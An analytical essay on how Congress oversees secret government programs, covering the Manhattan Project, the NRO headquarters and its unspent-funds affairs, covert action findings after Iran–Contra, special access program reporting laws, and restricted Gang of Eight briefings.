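Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money. He is not a neutral witness, since he led the tour and they had come to inspect his spending. Edmondson, who has compared some of his claims with other records, advises taking them "with a grain of salt", and she found no record of what Engel thought. The National Counterintelligence Center also reports that the five returned convinced that the money had been well spent, but this too is the government's version. The best evidence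 that they were satisfied is probably that the group included Engel, who had been the most eager to find waste.

Even a hostile inspector could have learned only some of what he needed at Oak Ridge. He could have seen that the factories existed, that tens of thousands of people worked in them, and whether the housing was lavish. He would have learned much less by asking workers what they were making, because most did not know, and at one plant officials had given them a plausible but false explanation of the process and the product.

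He also could not have asked for a test result. The plants at Oak Ridge were producing uranium for a bomb that the Army did not test before dropping it on Hiroshima on August 6. The July 16 test in New Mexico was of the other design, which used plutonium. In May, even the project's own scientists could only predict that either design would work.

### Was this oversight or consent?

Pry disputes the common claim that Congress played no part in the Manhattan Project, arguing that the project would have been impossible without it. He is surely right about the funding. Before officials obtained the new funds, they told the leaders of both parties the project's cost, its purpose and the risks of delay. The leaders could have refused. Their colleagues had chosen them, and knew that in wartime they would sometimes have to make decisions in private. A defender of this arrangement can add that the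 one complaint to reach Congress, about waste, ended with critics touring the plant.

The case that Congress merely consented is stronger for 1944. Seven members agreed on behalf of all 531, after a single meeting in each chamber. There is no sign they attached conditions, asked for progress reports or sought a second opinion. They also promised to keep their colleagues from asking questions, so they helped maintain the secrecy they might have supervised. Senator Millard Tydings recalled in 1947 that Marshall had asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars without saying what it was for, and that the committee had asked whether a billion would be enough. Tydings may have embellished the story, but it fits the silence Edmondson found in the debates.

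Engel's inquiry in 1945 looks more like oversight. He had a suspicion, used a threat to get past a refusal, and went to see for himself. But he was checking only for waste, and he could not have discovered the larger questions about the bomb from a cost table or a factory tour. On April 23, while the Oak Ridge tour was still being prepared, Groves (1945) estimated in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that each bomb would have the effect of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. Stimson soon asked Truman to appoint a group to advise on how to use the weapon. Stimson named it the Interim Committee because he expected Congress to want a permanent body after the war.

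The seven leaders agreed to pay for a weapon, but nobody asked Congress whether to drop it on a city or what to do when other countries built their own. Such consent may have been the most Congress could give while the country feared a German bomb. Congress set itself a higher standard for peacetime in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), whose purposes include a program of administration that would enable Congress "to be currently informed" so that it could pass further laws as needed.

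## What can budget review reveal about a secret program?

Congress paid for the atomic bomb through disguised accounts. In the decades that followed, it set up a yearly procedure for secret spending, in which agencies describe their programs in writing and committees vote on the amounts. Readers of these documents can learn a good deal about a program's size and growth if the agency lists the program separately and someone adds up the figures. When the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates the country's spy satellites, put up a headquarters for more than $300 million, the agency did not list the project separately and nobody added up the figures.

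### One year's money

An intelligence agency begins preparing its request long before the federal fiscal year starts on October 1, and each stage of the budget process produces a different document about its money.

| Stage | Main document | Who can read it | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Congressional budget justification book, a classified account of the agency's programs and their costs | Members and staff of the intelligence committees and of the appropriators' defense subcommittees | Growth, new projects, staffing |
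| Authorization | Public act with a classified schedule of amounts | Anyone can read the act; the committees and the executive branch hold the schedule | The limit on each program |
| Appropriation | Public defense spending act with a classified annex | Anyone can read the act; appropriators and the agencies use the annex | Where Congress cut or added money |
| Transfer | Letter asking to move money to another purpose | The committees that must approve it | Which project has grown or run short |
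| Spending | Accounts of what is left over | Managers, and overseers who ask | Delays, or requests that were too large |
| Audit | Report on the accounts | The agency and the committees | Whether the earlier papers were accurate |

The layout of the justification book strongly affects what a reader notices. At an August 1994 hearing, printed as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), officials explained that agencies in the early 1990s divided their requests into three parts. The "base" was the cost of maintaining the country's existing intelligence capability, "ongoing initiatives" were improvements that Congress had already approved, and "new initiatives" were further improvements. A working group of congressional and intelligence staff had devised this format some years before.

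Budget review draws attention to changes, which helps a small staff with a large budget book to read. But it can miss a new project funded within an unchanged total. Suppose an agency has a base budget of $1 billion two years in a row. In the second year, leases worth $60 million expire, and the agency spends the $60 million on a new building. The base has not grown and the budget lists nothing under new initiatives, so a reader would find the building only by asking what the base contained.

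Authorizers can add instructions in the reports that accompany their bills, such as an order to seek approval before buying land. Appropriators then grant the money, often in public accounts with names like "Selected Activities" and "Special Programs". If plans change during the year, an agency must go back to the committees to shift a large sum. Its request can reveal more than the annual budget book because the agency must name the project that needs the money. Senate staff first received details of the NRO's four-tower headquarters in November 1992, when the office wanted to move $22 million to the project. The CIA also has a contingency reserve for urgent, unforeseen operations, and it must notify the intelligence committees when it uses the reserve.

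A committee can get a cost figure from an agency more easily than it can control that figure. Jimmie Hill, the NRO's deputy director, told the senators that his office would give their staff the cost of one part of a spacecraft if the staff asked. The office did not want that part to have its own budget line, because Congress might then set the amount, while the NRO's contract covered only the spacecraft as a whole. His objection was practical, but it meant that much of what the committee learned would depend on what it asked.

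### What the published totals show

The public sees only the total budgets for intelligence. Since 2007 the law has required the director of national intelligence to publish the total for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA, the NRO and other national agencies. It was $76.5 billion in fiscal year 2024. The Pentagon reported $29.8 billion for the Military Intelligence Program, which serves commanders in the field, for a combined $106.3 billion.

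The national total rose by $4.8 billion, or about 7 percent, from $71.7 billion the year before. A citizen can compare that with inflation or with the growth of the defense budget. The total does not show which agency received the increase, or whether it paid for satellites, analysts or higher fuel bills. One program may have doubled while another closed. A headquarters costing $100 million a year would account for 0.13 percent of the total, and an operation costing $5 million for less than 0.01 percent. These figures exclude secret weapons programs that are not part of intelligence.

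### Who wanted to read the budget?

For the CIA's first three decades, very few people read its budget papers. Its money was in other departments' accounts, mainly the Pentagon's, and a few senior members of the appropriations and armed services committees knew where. A 1949 act allowed the agency's director to account for confidential spending with only his own signed certificate.

Those members could have demanded almost any figure, since the agency had no other source of money. Yet between 1947 and 1974 few legislators took part in its budget hearings, and one CIA official recalled having to beg the committees to hold them. The official had reason to remember his agency as cooperative, but Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who helped oversee the CIA, said much the same in 1956. He told the Senate that the agency's officials were willing to speak but that members were reluctant to seek information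 that he personally "would rather not have".

The intelligence committees that later took over had more members and more staff, but their members still had little electoral incentive to do oversight, as Zegart describes. A member who spends a week reading a justification book in a secure room cannot tell voters what was in it. Zegart also considers expertise scarce. The subject takes years to learn, and both chambers limited how long members could serve on these committees to keep them from growing too close to the agencies, which removed members at about the time they had learned what to ask. The Senate dropped its limit in 2004, but the House kept one.

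Congress also left control of intelligence spending with the appropriations committees. Their defense subcommittees decide how much the spy agencies receive, but they must also consider the rest of the military budget. The intelligence committees have more time to study a satellite, but an agency that dislikes their terms can ask the appropriators to fund the satellite anyway. Zegart considers this split a serious weakness because the committees that know more about a program have less power over its funding.

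Buildings should have been easier for Congress to judge than satellites, because everyone has some idea of what an office should cost. Martin Faga, who directed the NRO from 1989 to 1993 and had earlier worked for the House intelligence committee, expected members to take an interest. They did not know what billions for satellites meant, he later said, "but they all think they understand real estate". *Westfields—Separating Facts from Flamboyant Headlines* (Moreno, 2015), which includes the remark, is the NRO's own history of its headquarters and largely a defense of the agency.

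### A headquarters in the base budget

Until the 1990s, the NRO was a loose federation of Air Force, CIA and Navy satellite programs, spread between Los Angeles and Washington. Senators on the intelligence committee pressed the NRO to bring the programs together. In November 1990 a Rockwell subsidiary, acting for the NRO, bought 68 acres at Westfields, near Dulles airport in Virginia. The government did not admit that the NRO existed until September 1992, so Rockwell also represented the project publicly. The plan grew from two towers to three and then, in 1992, to four.

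In 1993 the Senate committee's leaders ordered a survey of all intelligence buildings. In late April 1994 a team of two auditors began to focus entirely on Westfields, and they soon obtained a chart showing a project cost of $347 million. President Clinton declassified the building on August 8, and the committee held an open hearing two days later. James Woolsey, the director of central intelligence, explained that $347 million was the amount budgeted and that the latest estimate of the actual cost was $310 million, including about $50 million for computers, copiers, furniture and similar equipment.

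Senator Dennis DeConcini, the committee's chairman, said his staff had searched the transcript of every closed hearing at which Faga testified and found no mention of the project. The NRO had nevertheless sent the committee a lot of written material, and its contents can be pieced together from the hearing record.

| Date | Document | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | Letter to the committee's chairman | Up to 1.3 million square feet, in three phases | Price of the land per square foot |
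| Early 1992 | Budget book for fiscal year 1993 | Three towers, 800,000 square feet | In the base, with no separate figure |
| Spring 1992 | Written answers to the committee's questions | Three towers, with the cost of speeding up a move for the whole agency | $402.9 million once added together, according to the NRO's director; "a little over" $450 million, according to Woolsey |
| November 1992 | Briefing for committee staff | Four towers, about 1 million square feet | $175 per square foot, with no total |
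| 1993 | Budget book for fiscal years 1994–95 | Four buildings, 1 million square feet, 70 acres | In the base, with no separate figure |
| Mid-1994 | Chart for the committee's auditors | The same complex | $347 million |

A staff member who had read everything would have known the building's size fairly well, but the cost was much harder to establish. At $175 per square foot, 1.06 million square feet would cost about $186 million, little more than half the amount budgeted. A reader could get a figure well above $186 million from the spring 1992 answers, but only by adding amounts together, and two senior officials who read the same answers in 1994 disagreed about the total by roughly $50 million.

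The budget books did not show what the building cost, because they included it under "mission support", along with travel, training, supplies and vehicles. A paragraph in the 1993 book described the four buildings but gave no price. Roger Marsh, the project's manager, told Senator John Warner, the committee's vice chairman, that the NRO had described the project fairly well in words but had "clearly" been negligent in not breaking out its budget.

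Hill said the new headquarters belonged in the base because it would not increase the country's intelligence capability, and so was neither an ongoing initiative nor a new one. This follows the wording of the categories, but the CIA had presented the extension to its own headquarters in the 1980s as a separate project, with its own budget and a picture of the building. Woolsey believed that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had also listed its new construction separately. Woolsey had let each agency's director decide the format of its budget book.

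Congress had also given instructions that should have revealed the cost. The conference report on the intelligence authorization for 1991 required the NRO to get the committees' approval before buying land or facilities. According to Warner, the office never sought specific approval for Westfields. The report for 1994 required every program to fully detail its whole request, including the base. The NRO put the building in the base again the next year. Hill said he had taken "programs" to mean "the flying programs", meaning the satellites.

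An audit can usually compare what managers said with what they knew. The auditors had trouble doing so here because the NRO had never budgeted for the headquarters as a separate item and struggled to work out the total cost when asked. Senator Howard Metzenbaum thought the agency's budget was so large that managers could find $300 million by saving a little in many places. If he was right, tracking the growth of the agency's total budget would not have exposed the building.

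### Had Congress been told?

The House intelligence committee held its own hearing on August 11 and sided with the NRO. Its chairman, Dan Glickman, concluded that the office had made no effort to hide the project's existence. Representative Larry Combest accused the senators of "inattention to their committee work". According to Moreno, investigators later counted 22 letters from Faga to the committees about the building.

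The House and Senate were partly answering different questions. The letters and budget books support the House members on the project's existence, purpose and approximate size. Warner himself said it was untrue that Congress had known nothing about the building. He complained that the Senate committee had not been adequately informed of the building's scope or cost, and the papers support him on cost. Even Faga conceded that senators might have looked at pieces of the budget without seeing what they added up to. Representative Norman Dicks, who defended the NRO, said the Senate could not have claimed ignorance if the project had had separate budget lines.

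Senators were also partly responsible for this. The committee's draft audit found that the NRO had never refused to answer a question about Westfields, though Warner added that it had given narrow answers when the questions were narrow. He pointed out that Congress could have cut off the money in any year if it was dissatisfied. Senator Robert Kerrey said that, given another chance, he and his colleagues would demand more data and withhold funds until they got it.

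Turnover made the problem worse. Between 1988 and 1994 the NRO, the CIA and the Pentagon all changed leaders, and staff members who knew the project left Congress. David Boren, who had chaired the Senate committee when the NRO bought the land, said nobody had made him personally aware of a construction project on this scale, although the September 1990 letter was addressed to him.

The discovery was also partly luck. DeConcini told a newspaper that his auditors had found the cost data "by accident". A 1998 magazine article that Moreno cites traces the audit to a Senate staffer's drive to Dulles airport in January 1994. He knew from a briefing that the project had four buildings, but was astonished by the size of what he saw from the road. Moreno suggests that DeConcini was using the affair against Woolsey, with whom he had quarreled over the budget and over a Soviet spy inside the CIA. That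 may explain how loudly he complained, but the total was still missing from the budget books.

In a November 1994 report on the project, a joint Pentagon and CIA team found no intent to mislead Congress. But it concluded that the NRO had broken the intelligence agencies' own budget guidelines, under which the headquarters should have been treated as a new initiative. The NRO had also answered each committee's questions without telling the other committees. Because the Pentagon and CIA shared responsibility for the NRO, they were judging their own subordinates, which makes their criticisms more persuasive than their finding that no one intended to mislead Congress.

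The team considered the construction cost of $153 per square foot reasonable compared with similar military and commercial buildings. But it also found that the complex, meant for about 3,000 people, had room for at least 500 more, and possibly 1,000. No independent reviewer had checked whether the NRO needed that much space, and an auditor who checked only prices would have missed the excess. Niskanen's model predicts a similar result, in which the legislature pays the true cost of each unit but buys too many units.

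Congress capped the project at $310 million. The Senate committee also directed that no intelligence construction project above $750,000 be authorized unless it had its own line in the president's budget. This closed one gap in the budget papers, but construction had never been among the NRO's largest costs.

### The unspent billions

In September 1995 the *Washington Post* reported that the NRO had accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent funds. The figure later rose to $2 billion, then to about $4 billion by May 1996. The published record does not show that the inquiry into the building uncovered this money, although Moreno connects the two affairs and attributes both to the same poor accounting.

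The money had built up because of how Congress paid for satellites. In a House debate of May 1996, printed in the Congressional Record, Dicks explained that Congress usually votes the full price of an aircraft carrier at once but paid for satellites in yearly installments. Managers kept a reserve in each program in case the next budget was late, and to avoid a rush to spend everything in September. Between 7 and 12 programs held reserves. Combest, who now chaired the House committee, added that satellites in orbit had lasted longer than expected, so the NRO had not yet needed the replacements that Congress had funded.

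An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a surplus can grow. Suppose the NRO keeps two satellites of one type in orbit, and each costs $800 million and is expected to last four years. The NRO must then replace one every two years, which costs an average of $400 million a year. If the satellites actually last six years, it needs a replacement only every three years, which costs about $267 million a year. A budget that stays at $400 million then produces a surplus of about $133 million a year, or $1 billion in seven and a half years.

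An overseer who knew the satellites' price, the number in orbit and how long they actually lasted could do this calculation without seeing the accounts. *Congress Erodes Intelligence Budget Secrecy* (1995), published in the Federation of American Scientists newsletter *Secrecy & Government Bulletin*, made a similar point soon after the story broke. Officials had said publicly for several years that satellites were outlasting their design lives and that replacements sat unlaunched. The article called it a mystery that the committees had not worked out the rest.

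The newsletter also used the affair to find the NRO inside the public defense budget. Newspapers had reported that appropriators cut the office by "more than $1 billion", so the *Bulletin* looked for secret accounts with cuts that added up to about that much:

- "Selected Activities", under Air Force procurement, had lost about $500 million.
- "Special Programs", under Air Force missiles, had lost about $400 million.
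- Congress had also taken back $180 million and $120 million that it had granted to the same two accounts the year before.

The total is $1.2 billion. The *Bulletin* inferred that the missile account paid for the Air Force's spy satellites, and that "Selected Activities" contained the CIA's share of satellite procurement and its own budget. This was a reasonable guess, and other sources supported it. It also shows why agencies worry about publishing even small pieces of a secret budget, since one leaked number was enough to identify two accounts.

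In the House debate, members disagreed about what the NRO had done wrong. Dicks called it "lousy bookkeeping" and said there was no evidence of waste, fraud or unauthorized spending. Representative Barney Frank thought the office had been clever, not careless. He argued that Congress had given it every reason to do the same again, because little of the money had gone to reduce the deficit. The administration and Congress had spent much of it on other defense purposes, including operations in Bosnia.

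Good evidence supports Dicks's explanation. The NRO's three programs had brought separate accounting systems with them, so nobody could easily produce one total. The figure rose from $2 billion to $4 billion as a new financial manager worked through the accounts, which need not mean that the surplus was still growing. But Frank's point about incentives holds even if nobody planned the surplus. A manager who may keep leftover money has little reason to report that a program needs less. In Townsend's model, any fixed budget without an audit has this drawback.

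The hidden balance had also distorted the 1995 debate over the intelligence budget, because neither side knew that one agency had billions to spare. Representative Bernard Sanders recalled that he and Frank had argued for a smaller budget, and that leaders of both parties had replied that the agencies needed every dime.

Congress responded by limiting what the NRO could carry forward to one month's funds. A program that spends $1.2 billion a year may therefore keep about $100 million, and a larger balance is a clear sign that something has changed. The NRO's director and deputy director left in February 1996 at the request of the director of central intelligence. The office then built a single accounting system, and by December 2014 it had received clean audit opinions for six years in a row, which no other intelligence agency had done.

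### What costs too little to notice

Budget review eventually worked at the NRO because the agency's faults were expensive. Its headquarters had too much space and its balances were too large, and an auditor could assemble figures on both. Budget review is suited to finding waste, hoarding and unexplained growth. As at Oak Ridge, though, familiar things drew most of the attention. Glickman observed that people can relate to a building far more easily than to "an obscure satellite system". Hill complained, with some justification, that the headquarters had never been the main issue. The NRO and Congress had been deciding how to consolidate satellite programs worth several billion dollars, but the open hearing covered those much less than it covered private offices and a sauna.

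An illegal program may need very little money. The CIA's Operation CHAOS collected information on American opponents of the Vietnam War and kept files on about 7,200 American citizens. It had at most 52 staff, according to the Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford appointed to investigate the CIA. An appropriator who studied the CIA's staffing in 1971 would have seen a modest counterintelligence office with ordinary salaries and no overrun, and cutting its budget by a tenth would have left 47 people doing the same work.

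Better accounts would not have helped much with the CIA's Operation CHAOS, because the fault was in what the staff were assigned to do. An auditor can confirm that the money went to the office named in the budget and that its staff did the work their superiors had assigned.

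## What can an overseer make a secret program justify?

An overseer who wants to learn what a program's staff are doing and why has to make someone who knows put it in writing. Congress requires this by law for two kinds of secret activity. Before the government begins a covert action, the president must sign a finding that the operation is necessary. For special access programs, department heads must send Congress descriptions, costs and reasons, some before the work starts and the rest while it continues.

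### A signature for every covert action

Before 1974, a CIA director could largely choose which legislators to tell about an operation. In 1970 President Richard Nixon ordered the agency to stop Salvador Allende, a Marxist, from becoming president of Chile. The agency used propaganda and separately tried to arrange a military coup. Snider's *The Agency and the Hill* found no sign in the agency's records that it had told any of its congressional subcommittees about either effort. Richard Helms, the director in 1970, later denied to senators that the agency had tried to overthrow Chile's government. In 1974 William Colby, a later director, told a House subcommittee about the propaganda but told only its chairman about the coup plan.

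A congressman read Colby's testimony and told reporters what was in it. In the uproar that followed, Congress passed the Hughes–Ryan amendment, which barred the CIA from spending money on covert action without a presidential finding. The president also had to give timely notice to six committees: armed services, appropriations and foreign affairs in each chamber. Until then, presidents could deny knowing about CIA operations that went wrong. A president who had to make a finding was answerable for the operation, and so had a reason to question it before agreeing.

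Legislators soon made use of the notices. In 1975 members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee raised concerns about a covert program in Angola after the administration notified them of it. Congress cut off the program's money that winter, but newspapers had reported on it by then, so the notice alone may not have been enough.

### How Iran–Contra got around the rule

In November 1985 the CIA helped fly missiles from Israel to Iran without a written finding from President Ronald Reagan. The agency's deputy director insisted on one afterwards. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, testified that the president signed a finding in December approving what had already happened. Poindexter also testified that he later destroyed the signed finding.

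On January 17, 1986, Reagan signed another finding, which authorized the secret transfer of certain missiles to Iran. In it, he also told the CIA's director, William Casey, not to inform Congress until further notice. Several months later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), Casey signed an agreement with leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, promising them notice before the government first supplied "significant military equipment" in an ongoing operation. He was still concealing the missile transfer to Iran from them when he signed it.

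The committees learned of the sales in November 1986, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. Under the 1980 oversight act, a president who gave no prior notice had to inform the committees "in a timely fashion". The Justice Department argued that the phrase left the timing almost entirely to him.

Meanwhile, National Security Council staff in the White House were helping to arm the contras, rebels in Nicaragua. Congress had barred the intelligence agencies from giving the contras military aid. The staff used money from foreign governments, private donors and the Iranian arms sales. The Hughes–Ryan amendment did not clearly apply to the staff either, because it covered only operations by the CIA or on its behalf.

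In 1987 Reagan issued a directive that required written findings and prohibited retroactive ones, but a later president could have revoked it. Congress put both rules into a statute in 1991. Conner explains in *Intelligence Oversight* that the same act repealed Hughes–Ryan and gave covert action its first statutory definition. Snider describes the Hughes–Ryan finding as written too, but Conner counts the writing requirement among the 1991 changes.

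The wording now in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* matches the events of Iran–Contra closely.

| What happened | What the law now requires |
|---|---|
| Reagan approved a shipment after the event | A finding may not "authorize or sanction" an action that "already has occurred" |
| The CIA acted without a document | Every finding must be in writing; in an emergency, officials must record the decision at once and produce a written finding within 48 hours |
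| White House staff ran an operation | The rules cover all "departments, agencies, and entities", and the finding must name each one that funds the action or plays a significant part |
| Foreign governments and private dealers took part | The finding must state whether the president expects outsiders to fund the action or carry it out |
| The contras received money that Congress had not voted | Before a finding, nobody may spend funds "otherwise available" to any part of the government on covert action |
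| Congress heard nothing for almost ten months | The president must report before the action begins, or else "in a timely fashion" |

The repair in the last row is the weakest, because Congress kept the phrase that the Justice Department had stretched. President George H. W. Bush wrote in 1991 that he expected to give any delayed notice within a few days. But he claimed a constitutional right to wait longer, and his assurance did not bind later presidents.

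### What a finding leaves out

A president who signs a finding determines that the action is "necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. The finding may not authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a statute. Normally both intelligence committees receive a written report before the action begins, and each committee's chair receives a signed copy of the finding.

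In extraordinary circumstances, the president may report a finding only to the Gang of Eight, with written reasons. Within 180 days, he must either give every member of the two committees access to the finding or give the eight a new statement of reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* points out that, under the law's wording, a president who tells nobody in advance must later inform both full committees, so he appears to lose the option of telling only the eight.

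A single finding can cover years of activity. If it authorizes help for a foreign army, officials might begin with radios and move on to missiles. So the president must also report any significant change or "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. Since 2010, in judging whether a new activity is significant, he has had to consider, among other things, whether it could cost lives, use a lot of money or seriously damage diplomatic relations if it became public.

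The law does not require a finding to include a cost, an end date or evidence that the action will work, but the committees can request all three. Since 2010 the law has also expressly entitled them to the legal basis for the action, though officials may still invoke the need to protect sources and methods.

Officials can avoid the duty if the activity falls outside the definition of covert action. The definition excludes activities meant primarily to gather intelligence, as well as "traditional" military activities and routine support for them. Secretly supplying weapons might count as covert action or as traditional military support, depending on who does it and how. The executive branch decides first, and the committees can dispute its decision only if they hear about the activity.

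### What the Pentagon has to report

The rules for special access programs are less dramatic and more like a form. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* prescribes an annual report, due by March 1, with the department's total request for such programs and the description, milestones and costs of each one. The secretary of defense also has several other duties:

- **New programs.** By February 1 each year, the secretary must give notice of newly designated programs, justify each designation and estimate each program's total cost. He must also identify existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission.
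- **Changes of status.** He must explain a planned change in a program's classification, or a plan to make its secrets public, at least 14 days ahead. In exceptional circumstances he may give less notice, if he explains why.
- **Changes of criteria.** If the department alters its rules for designating special access programs, he must promptly tell the committees, with reasons.
- **Waivers.** He may waive parts of these reports only case by case, and must then give the omitted information, with his reasons, to the chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee.

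The secretary has to justify designating a new program as a special access program, which means explaining why it needs extra secrecy. He does not have to explain in that report why the country needs the program. The list of similar programs may be more useful, because it gives a legislator something to compare the new one with, which the appropriators who questioned the Manhattan Project did not have.

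A 2016 law set December 31, 2021 as the end date for the annual reports on existing and new programs. Unless a later act has revived them, the Pentagon's firmest remaining duty is to notify the defense committees 30 days before a program starts. The statute does not specify what that notice must contain. Congress has used the same reporting form elsewhere, so it is still useful to know what a reader could learn from it.

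### An invented entry

The program below is invented. The entry follows the Title 10 format and imagines a report submitted in early 2027.

| Item | COPPER FINCH (invented) |
|---|---|
| Description | Develops equipment to help deployed forces avoid detection |
| Milestones | Design review in 2025 (done); first full test in 2028 |
| Actual cost | 2024: $40 million; 2025: $95 million; 2026: $180 million |
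| Current year | 2027: $210 million |
| Request | 2028: $260 million |
| Later years | 2029: $240 million; 2030: $150 million; 2031: $60 million; 2032: $20 million |
| Estimated total | $1,400 million |

An informed reader would first add up the yearly figures, which total $1,255 million. That leaves $145 million for the years after 2032, even though spending will have fallen to $20 million by then. The managers may be planning an undisclosed production run or keeping a reserve.

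The reader would then compare the money with the milestones. By the end of 2028 the program will have spent $785 million, or 56 percent of its estimated total, and may only just have its first test results. A committee could withhold part of the 2028 money until it sees those results. If the previous year's report had put the test in 2027 and the total at $1,150 million, the reader could also ask why the test had slipped by a year and the estimated total had grown by 22 percent. The statute does not require managers to point out such changes, so someone on the committee's staff has to keep the old reports and compare them with the new ones.

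This arithmetic would not show how COPPER FINCH works. It might be a paint that weakens radar reflections, or software that secretly searches soldiers' private phones for messages that give away their position. The description, milestones and costs would fit either, but the software would raise serious legal questions. The entry also does not show what counts as passing the test, and managers could choose an easy one. A committee member could ask about all of this at a hearing, but would first have to suspect that a one-line description left out something important.

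### Programs outside the Pentagon

In 1993, Congress extended this kind of reporting requirement to civilian departments, in a provision now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense). The provision exempts the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, because other reporting rules cover them. A department head may leave details out of the written report but must still give them to the same committees and leaders, so this waiver is much weaker than the Pentagon's.

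The U.S. Code's term for such programs at the intelligence agencies is "controlled access program". An agency head must notify Congress before creating one, or even a new compartment or sub-compartment inside one. The law also restricts moving a capability from a controlled access program to another kind of program, which makes it harder to avoid a reporting rule by changing a label. The Pentagon has a similar problem with programs protected by "alternative compensatory control measures", which restrict access without giving a program the formal status of a special access program. Title 10 requires nearly the same reports for those.

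Even so, some parts of the government remained outside these rules. Congress addressed them on March 15, 2022, in the U.S. Code section *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*. The section covers special access programs and "any similar sensitive program established anywhere in the Federal Government", including those set up at the president's direction.

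| | Pentagon | Civilian departments (1993) | Previously uncovered parts of government (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Armed services and appropriations committees | Party leaders, committees with jurisdiction, and each chamber's general oversight committee | The four party leaders |
| Waived details | Go only to chairs and ranking minority members | Go to the same committees and leaders | No waiver |
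| Before a program starts | Notice and a 30-day wait | Notice and a 30-day wait | Notice and a 30-day wait |
| Before it spends money | No further condition | No further condition | The responsible official must brief the four leaders |

Congress's reasons for passing the 2022 law are much harder to establish than the date. The law was part of a huge spending act, where it appeared under "Other Matters" between a provision transferring a Congressional Gold Medal and one on firefighters' pay. The Senate Democrats' *Summary of Division O* describes it in one line as "a technical correction regarding Executive Branch reporting requirements". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021), a bill from the previous October, included a section on oversight of "certain special access programs". That section may have been an earlier version of the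 law, but the similar title doesn't prove it.

The wording suggests a better explanation for the 2022 law than "technical correction". The 1993 law applies only to special access programs that department or agency heads set up using their authority to classify information. A secret program that White House staff ran on the president's orders might therefore have fallen outside every reporting statute, provided it was not a covert action. Iran–Contra had shown that White House staff could run secret operations, but the summary does not link the 2022 law to that affair or to any particular program.

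Read literally, the new law exempts any civilian department that already has a special access program, because the 1993 law covers that department. But the 1993 law covers only special access programs, so another sensitive program in the same department might still fall under neither law.

### When are written reasons worth having?

A duty to give reasons is useful even if nobody questions them at the time, because it leaves a dated record and the name of a person who can be held to it. Poindexter said he destroyed the December 1985 finding because it would have embarrassed the president politically, which is good evidence that the document mattered. Since 1991 each committee chair has had to receive a copy of any such finding, and an official would find those copies harder to destroy.

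The record can also help hold legislators to account. Senator Stuart Symington was briefed for years on the CIA's paramilitary program in Laos, and the agency arranged several visits there for him. Yet when he disclosed the program in 1971, he called it "a secret war". The president must now record which members of Congress received each finding and on what date, which would make it harder for a senator to act surprised by a program he had been told about.

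But a program's reasons are useful to an overseer only to the extent that the overseer can test them. In March 1961, CIA director Allen Dulles told a House subcommittee about the plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba, which became the Bay of Pigs invasion. Several members asked how roughly 1,000 men could defeat an army of 200,000. Dulles replied that he expected them to "light the fuse" of a general uprising.

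The members had asked the right question and received a direct answer, but they had no way to check it. According to Snider, the CIA had made relatively little progress by the previous autumn in building a guerrilla force inside Cuba. A member who knew that could have asked who was going to rise up. No uprising came, and the fighting was over two days after the landing.

A formulaic reason gives an overseer nothing to question. Officials can call any covert action, from a radio station to a coup, "important to the national security." An overseer learns more by requiring a prediction that could prove false, such as how many fighters will join by a certain date, and by asking what the program's managers will do if fewer do.

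A reporting duty also doesn't help an overseer find a program whose managers ignore the duty. An overseer who already knows that a program exists can learn something from a missing report. Otherwise, if the party leaders receive nothing on February 1, they cannot tell whether the rest of the government has no secret programs to declare or has decided not to declare them.

### What a funding ban adds

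Without a funding ban, officials who fail to report have broken the law, but their program can keep spending. A ban makes the spending itself unlawful until they comply. It also gives more people a reason to insist on compliance. An agency's lawyers and finance officers can hold up a contract until they see proof that the required briefing took place. They can do this without knowing how the program works, so the check exposes little secret information.

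How much Congress learns depends on the exact condition for lifting the spending ban. Under the covert action statute, the ban ends when the president issues the finding, even if Congress has not heard about it. Under the 2022 law, the ban lasts until the responsible official has briefed the four leaders. But the law does not define a briefing, so an official could technically comply with a few vague sentences, and the leaders would have to insist on more.

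Neither ban gives Congress a veto. Senator Howard Baker made sure the 1980 act stated this explicitly for covert action. Leaders who object after a briefing can press the president to change course or ask their colleagues to cut off the money. Cutting off money for covert action may take time, because the CIA can usually start with its contingency reserve and needs Congress only to refill it, generally once a year, so a short operation could be over before the next refill.

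Secret programs can also use money that Congress never appropriated, as the contras' supporters did. The covert action ban therefore applies to any funds available to the government, and it bars officials from spending those funds or directing others to spend them. The 2022 law bars the offices it covers from spending any funds on an unbriefed program, but it doesn't expressly bar them from directing others to spend, so it might not apply if a foreign government paid the participants directly, as some did with the contras.

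## What happens when only a few legislators are briefed?

Several of these laws let officials meet their duty to inform Congress by briefing a few senior members. Roosevelt's officials did much the same in 1944, when they told seven legislators about the atomic bomb. Members briefed this way usually lack the lawyers, documents and votes that a committee would need to act on the information.

### Three restricted channels

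Congress created the Gang of Eight procedure in 1980, after President Carter had told nobody in Congress beforehand about an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". The procedure covers only covert action, and the law lets the president decide when circumstances are extraordinary enough to use it. In 1991 congressional negotiators wrote that they intended it for operations so sensitive, or so dangerous to life, that as few people as possible should know about them. According to the Congressional Research Service, they also expected the president to restrict knowledge just as tightly inside the executive branch.

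The Gang of Four consists of the chairs and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees. No statute or committee rule provides for briefing only these four members. The Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* describes an informal practice that is older than the committees and that agencies have used since 1980 mainly for sensitive intelligence collection. Officials justify it by a clause telling them to inform the committees with "due regard" for protecting sources and methods. Before the Senate confirmed James Clapper as director of national intelligence and Leon Panetta as head of the CIA, both promised to reserve such briefings for exceptional cases.

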